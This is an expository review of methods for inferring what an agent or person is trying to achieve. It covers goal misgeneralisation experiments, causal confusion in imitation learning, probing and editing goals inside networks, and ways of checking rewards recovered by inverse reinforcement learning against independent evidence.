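These scores are for models from 2021. Gandhi and colleagues did not test standard IRL methods, which need to try out actions in the environment. They also had not yet shown these videos to infants, and based the expected answers on earlier infant studies that used different displays.

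### Inferring a task from one to three demonstrations

A robot that learns from a person has to separate the parts of a demonstration that matter from those that are incidental. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that does this from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes explanations of what the person was trying to do, each written as a short program that turns any scene into a list of goals and constraints. A planner then finds other ways of meeting them and scores how sensible the person's actions would have been if the explanation were true. The model uses these scores to improve its proposals, and the robot applies the best program to a new scene.

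The alternatives matter because a detour is informative only if a more direct route was available. The gap in the wall in Baker and colleagues' mazes matters for the same reason. If the table is clear and someone carrying a mug still goes by way of the sink, they probably wanted something there.

The same reasoning applies to how the person moves the mug. Let r be the share of sensible ways to put a mug on a coaster that also keep it upright. If the person chooses sensible movements in proportion to the probabilities the planner gives them, a demonstration with an upright mug is 1/r times as probable if staying upright is part of the task as it is otherwise. If r is 1/50, one demonstration favours that explanation by 50 to 1. A feature that would occur by chance half the time gives odds of only 2 to 1, or 8 to 1 after three independent demonstrations. The calculation always favours the stricter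 explanation when every demonstration fits it, so an incidental habit that appears in all of them can look like part of the task. Varied demonstrations help to prevent this.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the other triangles to another. On the 25 simpler tasks, the robot's plan for a new scene was correct 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19% and 22%.

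For comparison, the researchers used answers from 23 people, who watched one demonstration of each task and wrote down what they thought the task was, then watched two more and revised their answer. A language model judged whether each explanation matched the true task, and people checked its judgements. The participants were far from perfect, and the system did better after three demonstrations than they did after one. After the same number of demonstrations, the system's best explanation was less accurate than theirs. The system matched them when any of its top five explanations could count as correct, but this comparison favours the system because each person gave only one answer.

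On a real robot arm, the system identified the intended task in three of four cases. After three demonstrations, its plans met the goal in 57% of new scenes. A version without the planner's scores met the goal in 10%, but only by coincidence, since it never identified the intended task.

### Goals that nobody reached

Rational Inverse Reasoning would fail Meltzoff's test because it gives zero probability to any explanation whose goal the demonstration never achieves. In an example from Zandonati and colleagues, a person holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down somewhere else, and the system cannot infer that they wanted it on the coaster. It can infer this if the person first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster.

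Allowing for failure changes the result. Suppose a person aiming for the coaster puts the mug down just beside it 10% of the time, while someone happy to leave it anywhere on the table puts it there 2% of the time. If the two goals are equally likely at first, one near miss raises the probability that the coaster was the goal to 83%, and three independent near misses raise it above 99%. The adult in Meltzoff's experiment missed in a different direction each time, which made it less likely that he was aiming for a spot beside the target.

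Plans can fail as well as movements. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead might use their only key on the wrong door and be unable to reach the room they wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) and Alanqary and colleagues (2021) treated people as planners with limited abilities, which lets a model attribute such a failure to poor planning. Zandonati and colleagues note that these methods usually choose among a limited set of simple goals.

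### Staged actions and real records

All of these tests have a known correct answer because someone staged the action. The benchmark's designers decided which object each shape would prefer, and Zandonati and colleagues wrote the tasks before anyone demonstrated them. Meltzoff notes that the adult in his test was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. The children who pulled it apart correctly identified the intention he was acting out, but his real intention was to look as if he were trying.

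Ordinary records, such as the moves of a chess game, rarely come with such a script. Researchers could look for failures that people later corrected, since a correction is evidence of what the person intended. But this would leave out mistakes that people never noticed.

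## Tests that change the agent's situation, inputs or internals

Researchers can run a trained agent in situations they choose, whereas they cannot change the circumstances of a recorded game or walk. They can therefore look for situations where a goal and a behavioural proxy lead to different actions, and see which one the agent takes. They can change the world around the agent, the information it receives, or the activity inside its network.

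### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated many different levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the character could reach.

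In the training levels, running to the right had always led the agents to the coin. In the tests, they still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The agents were much less likely to miss the coin in the test when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

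The experiment did not show which proxy the agents had learned, since running right and running to the wall look the same in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the character pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent kept going right. But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

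Sometimes the training does not determine which behaviour is correct. In a maze game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent therefore preferred colour to shape, although its rewards gave it no reason to prefer either.

Such preferences can be quite consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, assuming Boltzmann choice between the two objects in a pair. In 89.7% of the pairs held out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents trained on one object and then another often kept preferences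 from the earlier stage. Consistent choices in new situations are therefore evidence that an agent has stable preferences, but those preferences need not match the goal its designers intended.

A failed test can also mean that the agent lacks the skill to reach the goal. Langosco and colleagues addressed this by comparing how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. It gave 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in large environments, which have too many possible goals to consider.

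### Rare situations and minimax regret

A few levels with misplaced coins may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied *proxy-distinguishing* situations, in which an agent can act optimally for a proxy goal and still do badly on the true goal. In one of their examples, a mouse's true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach that corner, so the mazes with cheese elsewhere are the distinguishing ones.

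Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels. Suppose that a share α of the levels are distinguishing and that the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other levels, so

average reward lost ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α.

If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, the corner policy loses at most 0.01. Real training stops at an approximately optimal policy, so if a loss of 0.01 is acceptable, it can stop at the corner policy. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does also depends on which policy is easier to learn.

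*Regret* is the difference between the best reward available in a level θ and the reward the policy π obtains there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An adversary chooses the levels in which the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese somewhere else, however rare they were to begin with. A policy that did the best thing in every level would have no regret anywhere. A policy within 0.01 of that ideal can therefore lose at most 0.01 on average in any mixture of the levels.

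Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. Standard training avoided goal misgeneralisation only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels in two of the games, and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible adversary, when given the best reward available in each level, worked in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000.

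But adversaries usually have to estimate the best available reward. One method used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in a level as its estimate. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the best reward available there. With these estimates, the same flexible adversary produced worse results than standard training.

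All of these agents learned from reward, which limits how far the results apply to imitation. In any maze the adversary builds, the reward shows when the agent has missed the cheese. An imitator learns only from recordings of what the person did, so to correct it in a distinguishing situation, somebody has to find out what the person would do there.

An agent that has learned to follow a walker's usual route can score well even if it predicts her unusual choices poorly, because rare situations have little effect on an average. Suppose the park gate was locked on one of her 100 recorded mornings, and a cloned agent gives only a 10% probability to the route she took that day. That choice adds just 0.01 × −log 0.1 = 0.023 to the agent's average negative log-likelihood.

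### Robots that return to the old place

Robots that learn from demonstrations fail much as the CoinRun agents do. *Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three such models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. When the researchers moved the target object, success rates generally collapsed, although one model, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the place where the bottle had been.

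If the robot goes back to the old place, it is not following the object. The scene may prompt a familiar movement whatever the instruction, or the words "salad dressing" may prompt a movement to a remembered location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations by also keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object in it, one that was not at its own training location.

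| What determines where the arm goes | Target moved, same request | Same scene, different request |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | The target's old place | The place used in the scene's original task |
| A location remembered from the instruction | The target's old place | The requested object's training location |
| The object in the image | The target's new place | The requested object |

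When the target was moved, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at its old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the target in 42 of 200 attempts. When the request was changed, three models followed the scene, while π0.5 and two related models mostly went to the remembered location of the requested object. Moving the target alone would not have distinguished reliance on the scene from reliance on the requested object's remembered location.

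### Causal confusion

An imitator can also pick up a proxy from its inputs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. An agent trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the agent brakes. An agent that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car, and it drives better.

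*Causal confusion* occurs when an agent relies on something that accompanies the person's action without causing it. de Haan and colleagues reproduced it by displaying the previous action on the screen of several Atari games. In Pong, the agent that could see the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared agents with and without access to the car's recent path. The agent with access predicted held-out recordings better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, so choosing between the agents by their predictions would have selected the worse driver.

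Researchers can find the true cause by changing one input and leaving the others alone. If someone switched the dashboard light on by hand, the human driver would not brake, so an agent that did would be mistaking the light for a reason to brake. With n possible causes, there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to test separately, so de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act with any combination of inputs hidden. They then either asked an expert what to do in the situations where the resulting policies disagreed most, or ran the policies and favoured those that earned more reward.

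*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that this work confuses causality with *covariate shift*, the change in the situations an agent meets once its own actions affect them. It proposes measuring that shift and correcting for it directly. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. Whichever is right, switching the light on would show whether an agent depends on it. An agent that passes this test brakes for the right causal reason, but it may still have no representation of what the driver wants to avoid.

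### Changing the clock in chess

People play worse chess when they are short of time, but Maia-3 and its predecessors do not receive the clock as an input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added time inputs to a network with the same basic design as Maia-3: the time control, each player's remaining time and the time spent on the last eight plies. For comparison, they trained a nearly identical network with these inputs replaced by zeros.

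In November 2026 they reported a test that kept the chess positions the same and changed the time information. They used positions from real games in which the player had been short of time, sampled moves from each model's predicted probabilities, and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves. The results below are for critical positions, in which the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

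| Who chose the move | Share of moves that were blunders |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| The model, given the real time information | 11.4% |
| The same model, given comfortable time information | 9.0% |
| The twin without time information | 9.5% |

The positions were the same, so the fall from 11.4% to 9.0% must come from the time information. The model's errors therefore depend on the clock, not only on the difficult positions that tend to arise late in a game. The test changed both the remaining time and the recent pace of play, so the table does not separate their effects. On another sample of positions, the blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

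Dziwniel and Lu also tested a larger version of the model, which matched people's moves in critical positions 4.9 percentage points more often than Maia-3 did. When they replaced each position's remaining times and recent pace with those from a random position played under the same time control, this advantage shrank by 4.3 points. The larger model had therefore learned how people's moves vary with the time available, which made it better at imitating them.

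None of this shows what the player wanted. Someone with four seconds left may be looking for the best move and failing to find it, or may just be trying to survive until the opponent's clock runs out. A quick check that loses a piece is a mistake in the first case but may be sensible in the second. Stockfish could count the check as a blunder, and the model learns to predict it, whatever the player intended.

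The 9.0% figure also describes the model. The players never faced the same positions with more time, so nobody knows how often they would have blundered. Dziwniel and Lu say their results describe models fitted to the data rather than human behaviour.

### Finding and editing a goal inside a network

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. If some of them represent the agent's goal, changing them should change where the agent goes.

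Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent controlled a mouse in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes separated, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The network therefore seems to have more than one goal, and the maze affects which one it pursues.

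The network has 128 *channels* at its halfway point, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 whose high values matched the cheese's position in the maze. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels with their values from another. If the channels represented only the cheese's location, the replacement should matter only when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the point where the routes separated in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information.

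Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work in every part of the maze, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the cheese was more effective than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese's location.

The edit is good evidence that these activations influence the mouse's destination. But it may work by changing the cheese's location as represented in the network, without changing the network's tendency to seek cheese. In a related experiment, subtracting the activity associated with the cheese made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding more of that activity had no effect.

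Researchers can also look for a plan inside an agent's network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on an agent that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the predictions required.

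To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added patterns from the probes to the agent's activations, marking the short route as never used and pointing the agent or box towards the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with patterns from untrained probes.

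| Route changed | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Even meaningless patterns made the agent take the longer route about 30% of the time, but trained probes did so much more often, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. In the successful cases, the agent still put every box on a target, so the edit changed its route but not its goal.

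### Why a decodable goal may not be in use

A probe's success shows that a network's representation contains information about a goal, but that information may have come straight from the input. In a maze task described in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a probe predicted the distance to the goal almost perfectly from a trained network's representation, and equally well from a random scrambling of the goal's coordinates. The coordinates already determine the distance, so the probe could learn to calculate it from either.

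A probe can also learn a proxy. If a probe for the position of a robot's target is trained only on scenes where the target is a red mug, it may learn only to find red mugs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which gives this example, therefore distinguishes *weak decodability*, where a probe works on familiar kinds of input, from *strong decodability*, where the same probe still works after a relevant change to the input. Neither shows that the agent uses the information. One check is *amnesic probing*, which removes the information a probe relies on and measures whether behaviour changes. Researchers using this method found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes.

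Information can affect an agent's decision without determining it. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that Leela's network represents moves it may play later. Disrupting the activations on the square where the third move of a winning sequence would land greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%.

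Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the same network had the right solution in an intermediate layer but ranked another move higher in its final output. Its look-ahead was working normally, and its separate prediction of the result also favoured the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and when the researchers counteracted that shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who had decoded the winning plan would therefore have described the network's computation correctly but predicted the wrong move.

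Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict in π0.5, the robot model that sometimes reached a moved target. *Attention* is the mechanism by which one part of such a network takes information from another. When the researchers moved an object, the attention from its name shifted to the new place, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction could influence the arm through the image or directly. Blocking the route through the image should make the arm reach the target less often if the network used the object's location, and make no difference if it did not. Blocking the direct route should make the arm reach the target more often if that route was pulling it back to the old place.

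By a strict count, the unaltered model reached the moved target in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the object's location, but a remembered place usually overrode it. In the original scenes, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes indicated the same place in those scenes, so ordinary testing could not have exposed the conflict.

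*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical about looking for goals inside networks, because very different networks can pursue the same goal. In its experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not identify from their weights which task each had learned. This is a good reason to doubt that a general goal detector would work on an unfamiliar network. It is less of a problem for experiments like those on the maze and Sokoban agents, where researchers look for a goal or plan in one network and check that editing that goal or plan has the predicted effect.

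### Designing a test

Suppose a chess player often exchanges queens, and a model fitted to the player's games does too. To find out what the model has learned, a researcher should first list the possible explanations. The model may have learned to play for a win, since exchanges often help the player who is ahead. It may have learned to seek calm positions, whatever the result. Or it may exchange queens whenever it can. This simple habit belongs on the list because it fits the ordinary games so well.

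The researcher should next find positions where the explanations predict different moves. In some, exchanging queens would lead to a calm position but give up a win. In others, exchanging queens would lead to a sharp but winning position, while keeping them would lead to a calm draw. The researcher should write down the predictions before running the model.

| What the model has learned | Exchange is calm but throws away a win | Exchange is sharp but wins |
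|---|---|---|
| To play for a win | Keeps the queens | Exchanges |
| To seek calm positions | Exchanges | Keeps the queens |
| To exchange whenever possible | Exchanges | Exchanges |

The test needs both kinds of position, because in each kind two of the explanations make the same prediction. The researcher also needs to check that the model can find the winning attack, since a model that cannot find it may exchange queens even if it is playing for a win. One way to check is to set up the same attack with no exchange available. Control positions that look equally unusual, but in which every explanation predicts the same move, would show whether unfamiliarity alone affects the model.

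Scoring should allow for behaviour that fits none of the explanations being tested. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot policies, pairs an instruction for one task with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training. It counts separately how often the robot completes the requested task and how often it attempts the task suggested by the cue, so a robot that drops the object is not counted as following the cue.

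The last step is to run the model and compare the results with the predictions. Suppose a model playing for a win would keep the queens in 80% of the positions where exchanging them throws away the win, and the other two explanations predict 20%. If the model keeps them in eight of ten independent positions, the result favours playing for a win by 4⁸/4² = 4,096 to 1. If it keeps them in five, the result favours neither prediction. Both predictions give exactly five a probability of only about 3%, so the right explanation is probably missing from the list.

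## Checking an inferred reward against independent evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function that researchers can check separately, whereas they can test a cloned policy only through its behaviour or internal activity. The reward function needs its own check because different reward functions can predict the same actions, and because a method that wrongly models how a person plans can represent the person's mistakes as preferences. The easiest checks use simulated people, whose reward is known, while the most demanding check uses the inferred reward to forecast how real people will respond to a change that does not appear in the data.

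### Recovering a known reward

In a *parameter recovery* test, researchers choose a reward function, simulate a person who acts on it, and check whether their method recovers it from the simulated actions. Suppose the simulated person values the main street 0.2 more than the side street and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. She takes the main street on 55% of mornings, and with enough mornings the method returns 0.2. A different result would mean that the method is faulty or that there is too little data.

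Passing this test says little about real people, because the simulated walker obeys the formula that the method assumes. Suppose instead that a real walker values the side street 1 more than the main street, but takes the main street out of habit on four mornings in five. On the fifth she chooses by the Boltzmann formula and takes the side street with probability 73%. Overall, she takes it on 14.6% of mornings, and the method infers a difference of

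log(0.146/0.854) = −1.8.

The inferred reward implies that she strongly prefers the main street, the opposite of the truth, yet it perfectly predicts how often she takes each street. Researchers can make recovery tests more informative by simulating people with habits, blind spots and faulty maps, but they have to think of these possibilities first.

Recovery tests can still show that a measure is unreliable even when the assumptions hold. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled people playing two road games. Their method, SC-AIRL, estimates how many steps ahead a person looks in each situation. The researchers simulated players with the fitted models, refitted the part that estimates this depth, and compared the new estimates with the depths used in the simulation.

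One measure was how much a player's depth changed near a vehicle. In the pedestrian game, the refitted values had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, where 1 would mean they ranked the players identically. Another measure, how much depth varied across all situations, had a correlation of only 0.59. Kim and colleagues then simulated players whose depth did not depend on the situation, so the true variability was zero. The method still gave a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for players whose depth did vary. Much of the variability it measures in a real player could therefore be an artefact.

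The simulated players chose their actions using the model's own planners, so this test could not show what would happen if people plan in some other way. It also tested only the estimates of depth, not the reward.

### Distances between reward functions

To judge whether a method has recovered the right reward, researchers need to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing them number by number can be misleading, because potential shaping can change many of the numbers without changing any choice, and doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same.

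*EPIC*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over those draws. If someone adds a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the extra terms cancel, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

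distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the standard forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

EPIC does not use the probabilities of an action's outcomes, so it can't recognise that two reward functions are equivalent when they differ only in how they spread the same average reward across those outcomes. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses these probabilities, and its distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind to show how much damage a small error in the assumed environment can do.

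A small STARC distance between two reward functions is reassuring only for the environment used to calculate it, as the side street with the unreliable gate shows. The first of the two reward functions gives 2 for the park and 0 for the busy road, and the second does the reverse. The side street is worth 1 on average under both, so the STARC distance between them is 0. If the gate is always open, the side street is worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, while the main street is still worth 1.2. The functions then rank the two streets in opposite orders, and the distance rises to its maximum of 1.

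Ignoring scale also discards information about how strongly someone prefers one option. With β fixed at 1, doubling the main street's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the predicted share of mornings on which the person takes it from 55% to 60%. Two reward functions can therefore have a distance of 0 and still lead to different predictions about a person whose choices are inconsistent.

A real person's true reward function is unknown, so these distances can only compare one estimate of it with another. Kim and colleagues made a simpler comparison, correlating the rewards from their method with those from standard adversarial IRL. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the driving game. Repeated runs of their method with different random seeds agreed only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The rewards are therefore not just accidents of a single run,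 but methods that share data and assumptions can also share errors.

Their results also show why it matters to remove the shaping terms. In one set of runs, the shaping correction accounted for a median of 41% of the variation in the scores that standard adversarial IRL gave to pedestrians' steps. Treating the whole score as the person's reward would have included a large component that need not reflect any preference.

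### Transfer to a new environment

Researchers can also test a learned reward by training a new agent on it in a different environment, then scoring that agent with the true reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines a reward as *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if the new agent scores within ε of the best possible score in each one.

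One demonstrator is not enough to guarantee this for every environment, because of potential shaping. In an environment with outcome probabilities P, the average effect of shaping on the reward for action a in state s has the form

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v gives a number to each state and the sum is over the possible next states. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different P helps, because a change to the reward must now have this form in both environments to go unnoticed. Adding the same constant to every reward always does, but it is harmless because it does not affect which policy is best.

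The *rank condition* says when constants are the only changes left. Let E be the matrix that copies each state's number to all the actions available in that state, and P⁰ and P¹ the matrices of outcome probabilities in the two environments. The condition is

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Each half of the combined matrix has rank |S|, so the total would be 2|S| if the two sets of changes had nothing in common. The constants account for the missing 1.

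This result assumes perfect knowledge of how both people act. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a counterexample to show what can go wrong when recordings are finite. It has two actions and two states, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0. In the first environment, the next state is the worthless one 75% of the time, whatever the person does. In the second, it is the worthless one 25% of the time, except that one action taken in the worthless state raises this probability slightly.

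The demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy planner and choose almost at random because their actions make almost no difference. A reward function with the opposite sign, which penalises the good state, predicts the same behaviour exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second. The rank condition still holds, as it does for any nonzero difference between the actions. In a third environment, where actions do determine where the agent goes, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 units of value. A person who spent every step in the good state would collect 10, with later steps counting for less.

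To avoid this problem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with *principal angles*, which measure how much the two environments' sets of unnoticeable changes differ. In the counterexample, the sets almost coincide. If the environments are different enough and the learned reward explains both demonstrators well enough, the reward transfers to any environment. With a single demonstrator, transfer is guaranteed only to environments slightly different from the original. Both guarantees assume that the possible rewards are bounded, which excludes the extreme values that made small changes damaging in Skalse and colleagues' worst cases.

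Errors in the learned reward also carry over to the new agent. Researchers usually estimate the reward first, then treat it as correct when planning in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that solving both problems together removes the most direct way that errors in the estimated reward affect the planning. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Both approaches still need a convention to choose one reward from the many that fit. They also both assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy formula, so solving the problems together reduces errors from limited data but not errors from assuming the wrong planner.

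Other people can be part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the example of rangers who want to predict what poachers will do. Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a reserve on half of all nights, and a poacher's choices show that going north is worth 1 to him on average. It could be worth 2 on nights without a patrol and 0 on nights with one, or 1 every night. If the rangers start patrolling the north on 90% of nights, the average value of going there falls to 0.2 in the first case but stays at 1 in the second.

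Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data collected under one fixed patrol can guarantee a good choice of new patrol. They therefore vary the patrols deliberately, choosing ones that will draw informative responses. The resulting loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

### Comparing the reward with other evidence about the person

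Kim and colleagues compared models fitted to real people with those people's answers to questionnaires. Fifty-two participants guided a pedestrian across roads within 30 seconds, using the keyboard to move in four directions or wait. Another 47, whose data came from an earlier study, drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car before running out of fuel.

SC-AIRL fits several planners to each participant. The planners share one reward function but differ in how many steps of reward they add up before relying on an estimate of the rest (2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 for drivers). Another network sets the weight of each planner in each situation. The researchers tested the models on 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, which were kept out of training. The outcome columns below give the average difference, in percentage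 points, between how often a model and its participant crossed safely or overtook every car.

| Model | Pedestrian actions predicted | Driver actions predicted | Pedestrian outcome gap | Driver outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% | 28.0 | 12.3 |
| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% | 51.4 | 14.6 |

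Behavioural cloning, which is trained to predict actions, did so best, though for drivers a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well. When the models acted for themselves, SC-AIRL came slightly closer than cloning to participants' outcomes. Its improvement over standard adversarial IRL is good evidence that limited foresight makes the planner more realistic, but weaker evidence about the reward, because both methods learned the reward in much the same form.

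To examine the reward itself, Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten types by whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. The learned reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, but in six of them participants waited more often than they moved forward. The full SC-AIRL model, which uses the reward to plan, did so in four.

This is not necessarily a failure, because a reward that favours moving can be consistent with waiting. Someone who wants to cross will still wait for a car to pass. Kim and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the reward is distinct from the policy. That would be an achievement, because the scores in adversarial IRL can end up as just the logarithm of the person's action probabilities. But an incorrect reward could also differ from the policy.

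The models may also have waited partly because of a penalty that the researchers supplied. When training the planners, the researchers added the games' own consequences to the learned reward. Pedestrian models received up to 100 points for finishing, depending on the time left, and lost up to 100 for a collision. The learned reward alone may therefore not explain all of the waiting.

The game's scoring rules provide some independent evidence. Players earned 5 points for each unit of progress and 50 for each second left at the end. They lost between 100 and 1,000 points for a collision, and received a small cash bonus based on their score. A reward that favours moving forward fits these incentives, but we can't tell from the rules how much each player cared about points compared with, say, avoiding an unpleasant crash.

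Kim and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity with planning depth, not the reward. Pedestrians with higher anxiety scores had less variable depth, with a correlation of −0.30. After controlling for how well they played, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Depth variability also did poorly in the recovery test. When the researchers simulated players whose depth did not depend on the situation, they still found a correlation of −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety scores. The link may therefore reflect how far ahead anxious people generally look rather than how much they adjust to each situation.

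The researchers correlated each person's *motor impulsivity*, a tendency to act without thinking, with how their depth changed near a vehicle. The correlations had opposite signs in the two games. In the table, an asterisk marks correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Controlling for | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 | +0.29* |
| Game score | −0.25 | +0.42* |
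| Risk and difficulty of the situations | – | +0.23 |
| All of these | – | +0.44* |

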